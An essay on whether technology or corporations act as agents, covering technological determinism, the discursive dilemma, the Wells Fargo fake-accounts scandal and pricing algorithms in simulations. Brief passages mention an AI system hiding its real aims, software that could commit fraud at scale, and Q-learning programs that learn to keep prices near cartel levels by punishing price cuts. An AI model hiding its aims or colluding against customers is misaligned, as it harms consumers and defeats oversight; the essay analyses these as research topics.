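Samuel Butler, who later wrote the satirical novel *Erewhon*, was a sheep farmer in New Zealand when he read Darwin. *Darwin Among the Machines*, his 1863 letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*, treats machines as a new kingdom of life. Butler compares the pocket watch with the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and suggests that clocks may one day die out as the great reptiles did. He says that usefulness to people plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals. He expects machines to become our superiors and to treat us about as well as we treat horses and dogs. It is hard to tell how far he is joking. He regrets that courtship between steam engines seems remote, and he ends by calling for the destruction of every machine and saying that if this is impossible, we are already slaves.

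Butler's joke contains a serious argument. People keep each machine because it is useful, and they end up depending on machines in general, though nobody decided that they should. But Butler also admits that machines cannot reproduce without us. What people buy and build therefore determines how machines evolve.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought the push came from a way of thinking. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) used "technique" to mean any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, including filing systems as well as machines. Suppose a hospital compares two ways of scheduling operations, and one gets through more patients a day. Once the managers agree to judge by that number, they have nothing left to decide. Ellul thought that modern societies handle more and more of life this way, until efficiency is the only consideration. He did not think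 every society must do so, because in his account the ancient Greeks deliberately held technique back as an exercise of self-control. So even in Ellul's view, technique grows by its own logic only among people who already put efficiency first.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner took up Ellul's theme in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), where he describes "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they have built. For example, a city builds roads so that its people can get to shops and jobs. Forty years later, its planners judge every proposal by how fast the traffic moves, and reject a new row of shops because it would slow the cars. Traffic speed has replaced access as their goal, and they may be content with that. If Winner is right, people's satisfaction with a technology is weak evidence that it gives them what they originally wanted.

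Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, comes closest to saying that technology literally wants things. He explained the idea at his book launch, in a talk published as Kelly and Myers (2010), *What Technology Wants*. A mobile phone depends on perhaps a thousand other technologies, which depend on one another. Kelly calls the whole web, including the people who maintain it, the "technium", and thinks it has a slight but growing autonomy. He says it wants things as a plant wants light, without awareness, and that it drifts towards more complexity, more variety, more specialisation and denser use of energy. The first hammer served every purpose, for example, but people later made specialised ones for breaking bone or pounding wood. Kelly sees the same trends in living things and traces them back to the Big Bang.

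We can test whether a plant seeks light by moving the lamp and seeing whether the plant bends towards its new position. Kelly offers no such test for the technium, and a trend towards complexity can arise without any drive. Stephen Jay Gould illustrated this point about evolution with a drunk who leaves a bar and staggers at random, towards or away from the wall of the bar. He can't walk through the wall, so after a hundred steps he will be about eight steps from it on average, though he has no wish to reach the street. Life had to start simple, so the most complex organism can become more complex over time while most organisms remain bacteria. The first tools were simple too. Inventors don't act at random, but their own aims explain the trend, so we don't need to suppose that the technium has an aim of its own.

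Paul Kingsnorth's "Machine" is the most ambitious of these ideas. He uses the word for the combination of power, money, ideology and technology that he thinks is replacing the natural world, and he gives it a spiritual character. As a judgement about what modern people have come to serve, this is a moral claim, and readers can debate it as one. If he also means that a spirit is acting through the machines, it is hard to say what we would observe that ambition and competition don't already explain.

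### "Discovered, not forged"

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is the best-known recent argument that technology is beyond our control. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water's arrival at the bottom. The argument relies on the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions, and doesn't treat technology as a spirit or an organism. For example, nobody could build a telescope before somebody had learnt to grind lenses. The essay calls this structure the "tech tree" and holds that people discover it rather than forge it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. A company that wants to recruit people for a controversial project has an obvious interest in persuading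 them that it will happen anyway, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

Their main evidence is that people often invent the same thing at the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France independently found the method still used to smelt aluminium. In 1937, Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed for a patent on the telephone on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design. Whole civilisations have also converged. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated fields, street grids, a currency and tax officials, although the Aztecs' ancestors had been out of contact with his own for more than ten thousand years.

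A small calculation shows how much follows from this. Suppose ten teams are working on an invention, and each independently has a one-in-five chance of succeeding within a decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89.

If one team quits on principle, the chance is still 0.87. But if a treaty cuts every team's chance to one in fifty, the overall chance drops to 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18. Simultaneous invention is therefore good evidence that one inventor's refusal makes little difference, but much weaker evidence about what happens when all the inventors face the same law.

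Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that laws have held back some technologies, such as nuclear power and human cloning. They say America could nearly give up nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and dams do the same job at a similar cost. They think nuclear weapons are a fairer test because nothing else can replace them, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop them. They accept that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but argue that it would take many decades to give anybody a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. They conclude that people can delay or regulate a technology that brings quick and overwhelming advantages, but cannot forgo it.

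Nuclear weapons are a less clear example of restraint than they may seem. Only nine states have them, although several others could build them, and South Africa dismantled the ones it had. But many of the states that chose not to build them rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. This suggests that most countries can forgo even an overwhelming military advantage when they have another way to be safe.

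The fullest reply is Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a guest essay published by the Cosmos Institute that goes through the Mechanize argument section by section. Drago also runs an AI company, Workshop Labs, whose products are meant to serve individual users, so he has a commercial interest on the other side. His title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. He thinks believing that technology is inevitable similarly relieves people of blame.

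Drago first disputes the history in the Mechanize essay, which lists the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations arrived at. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo on the animals' backs. The Romans made a durable concrete that nobody worked out how to reproduce for nearly two thousand years. These cases refute the claim that every society develops roughly the same things in the same order. They are less of a problem for the weaker claim that useful technologies tend to spread eventually, since wheeled transport is now common in Mexico.

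He then accuses Barnett and colleagues of changing their claim halfway. They first say that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, but later limit this to technologies with a decisive advantage. If the only sign of a decisive advantage is that people built the technology, no evidence could count against the claim. The complaint is fair, but they could answer it by saying in advance which technologies are decisive, as they do for AI. They expect a country that rejects AI to fall far behind, because a machine could in principle perform any task.

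Drago's strongest example is renewable energy. For a long time nothing could replace fossil fuels at a similar price. Governments and investors paid for wind and solar power when they made no commercial sense, and large-scale production then lowered their cost until they could compete. Barnett and colleagues say that a society can choose only where substitutes exist, but Drago argues that it can sometimes create them. This is their main disagreement, and it matters more than the example of the wheel.

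For AI, then, the question is whether anyone can create a substitute for full automation. Barnett and colleagues think not. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person to push it, they argue, whereas a thousand humanoid robots can clean a thousand rooms with no one there. Drago proposes tools that make people more productive, AI systems loyal to a single user, and very capable systems confined to narrow fields. He argues that such tools would have more customers than automation and would therefore improve faster. He took the clumsiness of autonomous agents in 2025 as evidence that these tools were already ahead, but agents have improved a great deal since. He admits that he can't guarantee success and that the chance may pass. People who have already lost their jobs to machines will have little money to spend on tools that help them work.

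Even if full automation is coming, its date may not be fixed. The Mechanize essay accepts that people can hasten it or wait for others to do so, and recommends hastening it. But Drago quotes an article that Barnett himself wrote earlier in 2025, which gave a roughly one in three chance that human wages fall below subsistence within twenty years, and a two in three chance within a hundred. Barnett thinks people could live well on other income, though he does not rule out that they could lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution. On those figures, the timing of full automation matters a great deal to people now alive, and anyone who speeds it up is responsible for doing so.

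### Selection between societies

Neither side in that dispute explains well why societies so often adopt technologies they could refuse. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed an explanation in a 2015 paper on technological determinism and set it out again in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He argues that military and economic competition forces societies to adopt them. This is his reply to an old objection to determinism, that technology makes new things possible but does not force anyone to do them.

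At first, many societies ignore a new technology or use it for whatever they like. When one society becomes richer or better armed by using it, its neighbours must either adopt it too or lose land, trade and people to that society. After this has happened enough times, most of the world lives in the ways that win such contests, whatever people would have preferred. Farming probably spread like this. A field feeds more people than the same area of forest, so farmers could outnumber the hunters next door. Farming could therefore spread even though, as Dafoe notes, the typical person's health seems to have got worse after its invention.

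In *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, Bertram had earlier put a similar mechanism into Marx's theory of history, arguing that better technology raises a society's chance of surviving conflict with others. Dafoe adds an account of where such an explanation applies. Historians who study a single invention closely find false starts, lucky decisions and arguments over designs, while those who study centuries find trends that no one's decisions seem to alter. Dafoe thinks both can be right because they are looking at different scales, much as wind and thrown stones explain the waves on a pond and the Moon explains tides around the world.

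His mechanism should work best over long periods and large areas, between societies that can reach and hurt one another, and for technologies that make a large difference to wealth or war. It should be weak where those conditions fail. The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested to him that fear of invasion hardly affects how Britain designs its cities, since it has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours. Dafoe accepted that military competition has declined a lot and that the world now shares much more of a single culture, both of which weaken the selection. But he thinks the fear of falling behind a rival still influences governments. He also points out that people anticipate competition. An aircraft designer tests a wing in a wind tunnel instead of learning from crashes, and a government can likewise reform before it loses a war.

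Dafoe's main case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, restored a social order with the samurai at the top, and firearms did not suit that order. They gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. In Dafoe's telling, the Japanese eventually forgot how to make them. In 1853 the American Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move against the wind, demonstrated his cannon and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. He said he would return the following year with more ships. After fifteen years of turmoil, the government that took power in the Meiji Restoration of 1868 set out to learn everything it could from the West.

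Japan gave up guns only in part. Some gunsmiths kept working under licence, and many farmers kept matchlocks to protect their crops from wild boar. Guns largely stopped improving because the country was at peace after a century of civil war and no one needed a better one. This fits Dafoe's theory rather well, since the trend stopped when competition ended and resumed when competition arrived from overseas. Wiblin suggested that Japan was free to stop improving its guns because it was surrounded by sea, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have lost that freedom far sooner.

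Two features of the case give reason to doubt a fatalistic reading. First, the delay lasted two centuries, which is a long time for the people living through it and much longer than any pause in AI development that anyone has seriously proposed. Second, Japan changed by choice rather than being conquered and replaced by a better-armed society. The mechanism needs no mind of its own, but it acts on people who can understand it, as Japan's reformers did. They saw what had happened to China, worked out what would happen to them, and chose to change.

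The dates in Dafoe's British example are weaker. Towns in Britain ran their own power stations for decades, which suited a tradition of local government but cost more than a connected system. In the interview he says this lasted until the Second World War, when the expense became too great, but Parliament had already set up the board that built the national grid in 1926. Cost still explains the change, but the pressure of war must have come mainly from the First World War.

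If Dafoe is right, people cannot count on steering technology by effort alone, because competition can undo what they achieve. He supports attempts to develop protective technologies early and gives the example of the seat belt, which could have been invented without a car. But this kind of steering requires someone to see two workable paths before others do, predict where each leads, and do something the market would not have done soon anyway. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's ratings of its answers, came largely from researchers worried about safety. Dafoe suspects that without them the industry might have developed it about two years later, because an assistant that ignores instructions doesn't sell. He therefore favors working on problems that companies have no commercial reason to solve in time, such as an AI system that hides its real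 aims.

### Who decides?

In "Technology: The Emergence of a Hazardous Concept", the American historian Leo Marx argued that the word "technology" is so abstract that people easily treat it as a thing with powers of its own and stop asking who uses it and for what. This use of the word is recent. The critic Evgeny Morozov traces its history in *e-Salvation*, a 2011 review of Kelly's book in The New Republic. For much of the nineteenth century, "technology" meant the study of the industrial arts. The economist Thorstein Veblen broadened the meaning when he used the word to translate the German *Technik*. By 1926 the historian Charles Beard could write that technology "marches in seven-league boots".

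Morozov mainly objects to what such sentences leave out. He cites a 2007 study by the Swedish group SwedWatch, which found about fifty thousand people under eighteen mining cobalt, a metal used in phone batteries, in central Africa. He asks whether the technium wants this or certain businesses do. Saying that technology requires cobalt hides the role of the mining companies, the phone makers who buy from them and the governments that allow the mining. Morozov also noticed that Kelly was offering companies talks on what technology wants, as a guide to investment. The worry extends to politics, because citizens who think a product is inevitable are unlikely to ask for a vote on it. Dotson (2015) looks at how people come to believe that some technologies are unavoidable, and applies this to "permissionless innovation", the Silicon Valley ideal of trying things out without asking first.

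This is a good objection to Kelly, and to anyone whose explanation stops at an abstract noun such as "technology". It works less well against Dafoe, whose explanation can be restated with people as its subject. Countries with steamships could force terms on countries without them, so the Japanese government bought and built steamships. This version identifies the people who acted and still explains why they had so little choice. Dafoe thinks reformers need such explanations because otherwise they waste their effort where the pressure against them is greatest. A phone maker that pays more for cobalt mined by adults, like a fish farmer who runs a filter while the neighbours do not, takes on costs that its competitors avoid. Its disadvantage is clear only if one looks at the competition as well as the companies.

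Morozov also points out that success in a market proves less than Kelly assumes. The QWERTY keyboard beat the rival Dvorak layout, he says, because it came first and retraining typists would have been expensive. Economists have disputed whether Dvorak is much faster. Either way, competition selects what helps each adopter given what everyone else already uses, which may be worse than what they would choose if they could all switch together. Dafoe thinks people exaggerate the importance of such accidents, and that most of the technologies we have would have won whatever happened early on. He is more likely to be right about steamships than about keyboards, since a bad navy harms a country far more than a slow keyboard harms an office.

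Technology can therefore have a direction without having a goal, just as water runs downhill without wanting to reach the sea. The Mechanize essay's comparison to a stream may be better than intended, since engineers have been diverting rivers for thousands of years. They work with gravity by digging a channel where the water will run by itself. Subsidies for solar power worked in much the same way, by making the cleaner choice cheap enough that later buyers could make it without any special concern for the environment.

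The four questions are easier to answer clearly for a single outcome, such as machines doing more and more of what people used to do. The first question is whether technology adapts its means to reach that outcome. Something like adaptation does happen, because people find ways round obstacles. When Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, smugglers took the designs abroad, and when America restricted strong encryption in the 1990s, the software spread over the internet. But the smugglers, like the fish farmers, were adapting to make a profit, and would have smuggled handlooms instead if those had been more profitable.

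Technology as a whole does not represent the outcome either. People and companies represent parts of it in their beliefs and plans, which can affect what happens. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years, held for decades partly because chip makers believed in it and set their schedules by it. Thousands of engineers worked hard to sustain a trend that looks inevitable from outside.

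On the third question, technology differs from most multipolar traps because some people want the outcome. Barnett and colleagues call full automation desirable as well as inevitable, and Kelly told his audience that people have an obligation to increase the amount of technology in the world. Many others want only the next product or a longer life, and would be alarmed by the overall outcome. So the result is partly chosen, but we can't attribute all of it to the enthusiasts.

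Technology as a whole has no single control that an institution could adjust, but people can correct particular technologies, as they did with human cloning and leaded petrol. Correction is easiest when there is a good substitute and rivals accept the same rule, and hardest once a country's income or defence depends on the technology. The Tokugawa shoguns could restrict guns because they had already beaten everyone in Japan who might have used guns against them, but no government today is in that position with AI.

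## The corporation as an agent

Unlike technology as a whole, a corporation has a head office, a board that gives orders, employees who carry them out and accounts that record the results. It can legally own property, sign contracts and stand trial. Christian List and Philip Pettit think some organisations also meet their conditions for agency, because they have beliefs and desires in the functional sense and act on them. On their view, a sentence such as "Microsoft wants to raise its profits" can be literally true, though most people would take it as shorthand for what Microsoft's managers and shareholders want.

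List argues for this on the grounds that social scientists explain what firms and states do by ascribing goals and beliefs to them, and he thinks they could not explain it otherwise. This gives us a provisional reason to think the goals and beliefs are real, much as the success of physics gives us a reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. He adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit the self-interested calculator of economics textbooks better than any human being does. The argument doesn't apply to every group of people, however. Pedestrians on a street do not form an agent, and neither do workers on strike, who act together but as individuals.

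The pedestrians lack organisation. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), the philosopher Peter French thought that a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of its organisation chart and its rules for reaching decisions. This structure turns the intentions and acts of many people into one corporate decision, which may differ from the one most of them would have made.

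### How a board can overrule its own majority

Suppose three directors have to decide whether their company should buy a rival. They agree to buy it if the price is fair and its products fit well with their own, and otherwise not to. Their opinions are:

| | Is the price fair? | Do the products fit? | Should we buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
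| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but if the board votes on all three questions by majority, it will declare that both conditions hold and then refuse to buy, against its own rule. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

If the board votes only on the purchase, it will drop the plan but be unable to give shareholders a reason that a majority of directors accept. If it instead votes on the two conditions and lets those results decide the purchase, it will buy a company that two of its three directors think it should not buy. With three conditions, if each director doubts a different one, every condition passes by two votes to one, and the board approves a purchase that all three directors oppose.

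The reverse can also happen. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Pettit describes a court that must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or the police forced a confession. One judge believes only that the evidence was inadmissible, another believes only that the confession was forced, and the third believes neither. Two of the three judges therefore favour a retrial, but if the court votes on each ground separately, it rejects both and refuses the retrial.

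Organisations often have to base a decision on their judgments about its conditions, because they make those judgments at different times. A board that told investors in January that the price was fair, and in March that the products fit, has little room to reject the deal in April. List cites formal results suggesting that a group may be able to stay rational only if its view on a question does not depend solely on its members' views on that question. List and Pettit therefore attribute a group's attitudes to the group itself.

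The dilemma proves less than it may seem to, however. Anyone who knows all the directors' answers and the voting rule can still work out what the board will do, and so can the directors. Director B, who opposes the purchase, can see where the vote on the conditions is heading and say that the price is unfair in order to block it. The price condition then fails by two votes to one, and the purchase does not go ahead. To explain this outcome we need to know B's motive, which an account that treats the board as a single mind leaves out.

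List rejects the individualist view that only people act. He accepts that a group can't act unless some of its members do, but he denies that this makes the group's actions theirs. For example, a clerk who posts a letter cancelling a contract helps the company cancel it, but is not the one who cancels it. In List's view, members are responsible for what the group does only if they knowingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation that did it.

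Sometimes the blame that falls on individuals in a corporation adds up to less than the harm seems to warrant. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) uses gaps of this kind to defend civil and even criminal liability for corporations themselves.

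List's answer is convincing up to a point. A person can't act unless some of their cells do, and nobody concludes from this that only cells act. But unlike cells, employees can have opinions about what the whole is doing, and they can resign, so a company's goals are never as secure as an animal's. Even so, the history of one large bank shows how far a company can pursue a goal that many of its employees think is foolish.

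### Wells Fargo's number

From 1998, the American bank Wells Fargo focused on "cross-selling", or selling more products to existing customers. The bank admitted in its 2020 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the US Department of Justice that it regularly published the number of accounts and products per household and presented the rise in that number as proof that the strategy worked. The stated purpose was to sell people only what they needed. The ratio was a plausible proxy for this, since a family that keeps its savings, credit card and current account at one bank is probably content with it.

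Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, traces how the target reached the branches. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) objects that the nominally independent inquiry was really "in-house", and that a shareholder advisory firm had given negative recommendations on all four directors in charge of it. The directors' account of the board's own conduct therefore deserves some suspicion. Their description of the sales system is better supported, because the bank later admitted much the same to prosecutors.

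Carrie Tolstedt ran the branch division, which brought in more than half of the bank's revenue. She and her head of planning and finance set its sales goals and raised them nearly every year until 2013. Managers called them "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them. Each region passed its goal down to its branches, and daily and monthly "Motivator" reports ranked managers. Early in 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn an extra $250 a quarter, and one who made thirteen could earn $800. But fear seems to have mattered more than the money. Employees who confessed to misconduct mostly blamed pressure from their managers, and many believed they would lose their jobs if they missed their goals.

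Each year's goal was also based on the previous year's sales, including accounts that customers didn't want. Suppose a branch opens 1,000 accounts in a year and customers want 900 of them. If the target then rises ten per cent a year and customers still want only 900, meeting it requires 200 unwanted accounts the next year and 310 the year after. Regional managers complained about this to Tolstedt's team, which usually treated the complaints as attempts to bargain for easier targets.

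Thousands of employees cheated. They forged signatures, ordered debit cards that no one had asked for and opened accounts in customers' names without telling them. Others sold unneeded accounts to people they knew, and one branch manager's teenage daughter had 24. The bank tried to measure quality as well as quantity, but Goodhart's law applied to the new measures too, and employees learnt to fake them. Because a new account counted only if it had money in it, they moved money into it from the customer's existing account and later moved it out. Because the online bill service counted only after a payment, they talked customers into making a token one. They also entered false telephone numbers so that the bank's satisfaction survey could not reach people who might complain.

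The bank's own analysis, covering May 2011 to July 2015, found 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit-card applications that customers may not have authorised. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, published these figures in its *Consent Order* (2016), which the bank accepted without admitting or denying the findings. The figures are an upper estimate for that period because they include accounts that merely looked suspicious. In 2020, however, the bank admitted that it had opened millions of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts and products between 2002 and 2016.

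The bank earned almost nothing from the suspect accounts and cards. About 99,000 of them incurred fees, which came to roughly $2.4 million, and the directors found that low-quality accounts cost the bank money overall. The target therefore no longer matched what shareholders wanted or what customers needed. In February 2014 the bank announced a record ratio for 2013, up 0.11 from the year before. Of that increase, 0.04 came from counting another product, and the rest came from accounts that nobody had used for at least a year.

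### Why nobody stopped it for fourteen years

Many people at the bank knew about the problem. In 2002 managers in Fort Collins, Colorado, dismissed a group of employees for faking sales. In 2004 an internal investigator reported that such cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680. That year Tolstedt herself emailed John Stumpf, who later became chief executive, that a bank that pays its staff by daily sales alone is "asking for trouble". In October 2012 the division's risk officer wondered why its head was putting together a plan that they knew was unattainable. A colleague replied that the head was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric".

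The bank mostly responded by punishing individuals. It dismissed over 5,300 people between 2011 and 2016, nearly all of them from the branches, but left the goals in place. When Stumpf learnt that the division was dismissing about one per cent of its workforce a year for this, he took it as a sign that almost everybody was honest, overlooking the people who had not yet been caught.

The departments that should have noticed a pattern were poorly placed to see it. Wells Fargo told its divisions to run their business "like you own it", and the risk managers in each division answered mainly to the person whose decisions they were checking. Human resources had records of the dismissals but no way to combine them, and the lawyers handled one case at a time. Until well into 2015, many people in these departments also believed that fake accounts did customers no harm, because they counted only fees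 and penalties as harm.

Managers also concealed the problem, which added to the delay. When a board committee asked in 2015 how many people the division had dismissed, managers gave a figure of 230, which left out most of them. According to Wells Fargo's directors, the board learnt the true number only from the settlements of September 2016. The division's leaders also played down the problem to a federal regulator. They developed a more accurate ratio that counted only products in use, but never published it, partly because investors might have asked about the past.

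Outsiders forced the change. The *Los Angeles Times* exposed the practices in 2013, the city's attorney sued in 2015, and the bank abolished its branch sales goals in September 2016. That month it agreed to pay $100 million to the CFPB (2016), $35 million to another federal regulator and $50 million to Los Angeles. In 2018 the Federal Reserve imposed an unusual penalty, forbidding Wells Fargo to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017 (Bloomberg, *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years*, 2026). In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle criminal and civil cases, including a $500 million penalty for distribution to investors, according to the federal deposit insurer's inspector general (FDIC OIG). The Federal Reserve removed the growth limit in 2025 and ended its enforcement action in March 2026, after repairs that had taken nearly a decade (Federal Reserve, 2026).

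### Did the bank want fake accounts?

Wells Fargo clearly pursued more products per household, and it changed its methods to get them. When its January sales campaign got a bad reputation, managers replaced it with a three-month one. In 2013 they added a product to the products-per-household ratio, which helped keep it rising. The bank also represented the goal in sales plans and scorecards, where an investigator could read it, and these shaped what employees did each morning and whom their managers promoted. Many people wanted the goal too, including executives whose pay partly depended on it.

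No sales plan called for the fake accounts. The employees who opened them wanted to keep their jobs or earn a bonus, and until about 2015 the division's leaders accepted the fake accounts as a side effect of doing business. The bank wanted more accounts per household, but it is misleading to say that it wanted fraud, even though it kept up the pressure that produced the fraud long after its managers had seen the evidence.

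The bank's beliefs are harder to identify. Wells Fargo knew about the problem by 2004 if a company's beliefs are whatever its files contain, but it didn't learn the scale until 2016 if they are what its board would say when asked. List says that a group agent has to be reasonably rational as a whole. By this standard the bank was a poor agent, because its investigators and its board had incompatible beliefs about the same branches. List and Pettit's theory fits the bank best on sales, where its chain of command was devoted to raising a single number.

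People could correct the bank easily once someone with authority wanted to. In 2012 customers were putting money into fewer than 80 per cent of new accounts. Then the goals grew more slowly and the bank tightened its controls, and by 2016 the figure had passed 95 per cent. We can't separate the effects of those two changes, but neither required redesigning the bank. The difficulty was that the person best able to lower the goals had told investors for years that the rising ratio showed how well the bank was doing.

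### Are corporations already a slow AI?

Some writers think corporations are already a form of artificial intelligence, one that people who fear AI have overlooked. The science fiction novelist Charles Stross called corporations old, slow AIs in a 2017 talk. Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, argued that year that the imagined machine that wrecks the world to meet a trivial target behaves like a company pursuing growth. He said both lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether the target is worth having. The computer designer Danny Hillis and the political theorist David Runciman have made similar comparisons that include states as well as companies.

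Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, takes the definition of an intelligent agent from a leading AI textbook and concludes that corporations literally satisfy it, since they solve problems and decide how best to achieve their goals. List similarly treats group agents as a special case of AI that runs on social "hardware" instead of electronics. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) extends the parallel to free will, on the grounds that a well-organised company arguably has intentions, alternatives to choose between and control over its actions.

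The comparison fits how Wells Fargo shaped its employees, because the bank rewarded whatever behaviour scored well, as AI training does. Its Arizona manager took the state from last to first in the sales rankings within two years, partly through intense pressure, and some managers there taught staff to sell customers several accounts on the same day. Tolstedt held the Arizona manager up as a model, and managers from other regions went to study her methods. Employees who moved between branches also took bad habits with them, so the fraud could spread without anyone ordering it.

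But *Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space* (2023) argues that a corporation is a human organisation, and so at most a hybrid agent. The distinction matters because people limit what a company can do. A company relies on human thinking, so it can work only as fast as people can read, talk and decide, and almost every fake account at Wells Fargo needed an employee who knew it was fake. It also needs consent, because employees can leave, customers can close their accounts and lenders can refuse to lend. Governments can identify a company and fine it, limit its size or dissolve it.

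In this case, the people inside the corporation restrained it less than one might hope. Employees complained for over a decade, and senior regional managers argued openly against the goals, but the people above them could overrule them. Quitting did not help either. Staff turnover in the branches was at least 30 per cent a year from 2011 to 2015, and according to one witness, Tolstedt thought there were always people willing to work there. But the employees did provide evidence. Lawyers for the directors interviewed a hundred people and searched 35 million documents, in which managers had explained to one another in plain English what they were doing and why.

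A firm's dependence on human minds would weaken most if AI systems did its work. List points out that people make up a group agent, whereas they only help bring about an AI system, which can then run with little or no human input. Software could open a million accounts before anyone reviewed the first hundred. Developers could train it to refuse or to report what it found, but copies of one system would tend to respond the same way. Wells Fargo, by contrast, had to press thousands of people separately, and some of them objected. Employees' consent would matter less as their number fell. Customers and investors could still leave if they found out what the firm was doing.

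The law would lose less of its power over a company run by software. Fines would still take the company's money, and a limit on growth would restrict a bank run by software as much as one run by clerks. But much of the case against Wells Fargo rested on what particular managers had known, and such knowledge is hard to prove when a program made the decision. List would therefore let autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions only if their makers had built them to reason morally or someone had agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that the first condition is too demanding for present technology and that there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that a party's agreement to take on liability closes the responsibility gap only if there is already good reason to hold that party responsible. There would clearly be good reason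 to hold a bank responsible if it had chosen the software, set its sales target and kept the revenue.

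## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Wells Fargo had to press thousands of employees to raise its number, but a seller can now let a program set its prices. Price competition is a multipolar trap, in which sellers undercut one another until their margins are thin and customers benefit. Competition law exists partly to stop sellers from escaping the trap by agreeing to keep prices high. In simulations, however, programs instructed only to earn profit have learnt to charge nearly as much as a cartel would, without any way to communicate.

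### How a program learns what to charge

The programs in the best-known experiments use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that Chris Watkins proposed in 1989. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can be in, such as "we both charged 1.78 last time", and a column for every price it could charge next. Each entry, called Q, estimates the total profit the program will earn from now on if it charges that price in that situation and makes its best choices afterwards. It usually picks the price with the highest entry, but sometimes it tries one at random. It then sees what it earned and revises the one entry it used:

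new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the new situation).

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest result gets, and the discount factor δ sets how much the next round counts compared with this one.

Suppose two sellers each pay 1 to supply a unit and both charged 1.78 last time. In the market that these experiments simulate, that earns each of them a profit of 0.323 a round. One program now tries 1.62, takes some of its rival's customers and earns 0.355. Say its old estimate for this move was 6.30, and the best entry in the row for its new situation is 5.90. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new estimate is

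0.85 × 6.30 + 0.15 × (0.355 + 0.95 × 5.90) = 6.25.

The price cut earned more money in that round, but the program lowered its estimate of the cut's value because profits had been lower after previous cuts. It can learn this pattern without any concept of a rival or a price war.

### Punishment without an agreement

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set two such programs against each other in a simulated market for two similar products. At the competitive price of about 1.47, neither seller could earn more that round by changing only its own price. A monopolist who owned both products would have charged about 1.92. The programs chose from fifteen prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, and had a memory of only the previous round. Each table therefore had 225 rows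 and 3,375 entries. The programs began by pricing at random and gradually experimented less.

The algorithms consistently settled on prices above the competitive level. On a scale where 0 per cent is the competitive profit and 100 per cent is the monopoly profit, they earned between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on how fast they learnt and how much they experimented. In the version the researchers studied most closely, the figure was 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 with three and 56 with four. Human subjects in similar experiments often keep prices above the competitive level in pairs but find it much harder in larger groups.

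The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its own price to about 1.54, and both typically returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The program that had been forced to cut its price lost 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit on average. When the researchers made the programs give much less weight to future profits, most of the extra profit disappeared, as one would expect if the prospect of a later price war had been keeping prices high.

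One practical weakness is that the programs learn slowly. With middling settings, they took about 850,000 rounds to settle, or roughly eight years at five minutes a round. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but much of what the program learns there is specific to one rival. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time.

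### Did they learn a strategy, or miss an opportunity?

Many economists use the word "collusion" only when sellers keep prices high by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts. Prices can also stay high because a program never learns that undercutting would be profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites research in which programs that learnt only from the prices they had charged could keep prices close to the monopoly level, while programs that also calculated what other prices would have earned competed normally. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes similar work by other researchers, in which programs with limited exploration reached high prices even though they had too little memory to threaten rivals.

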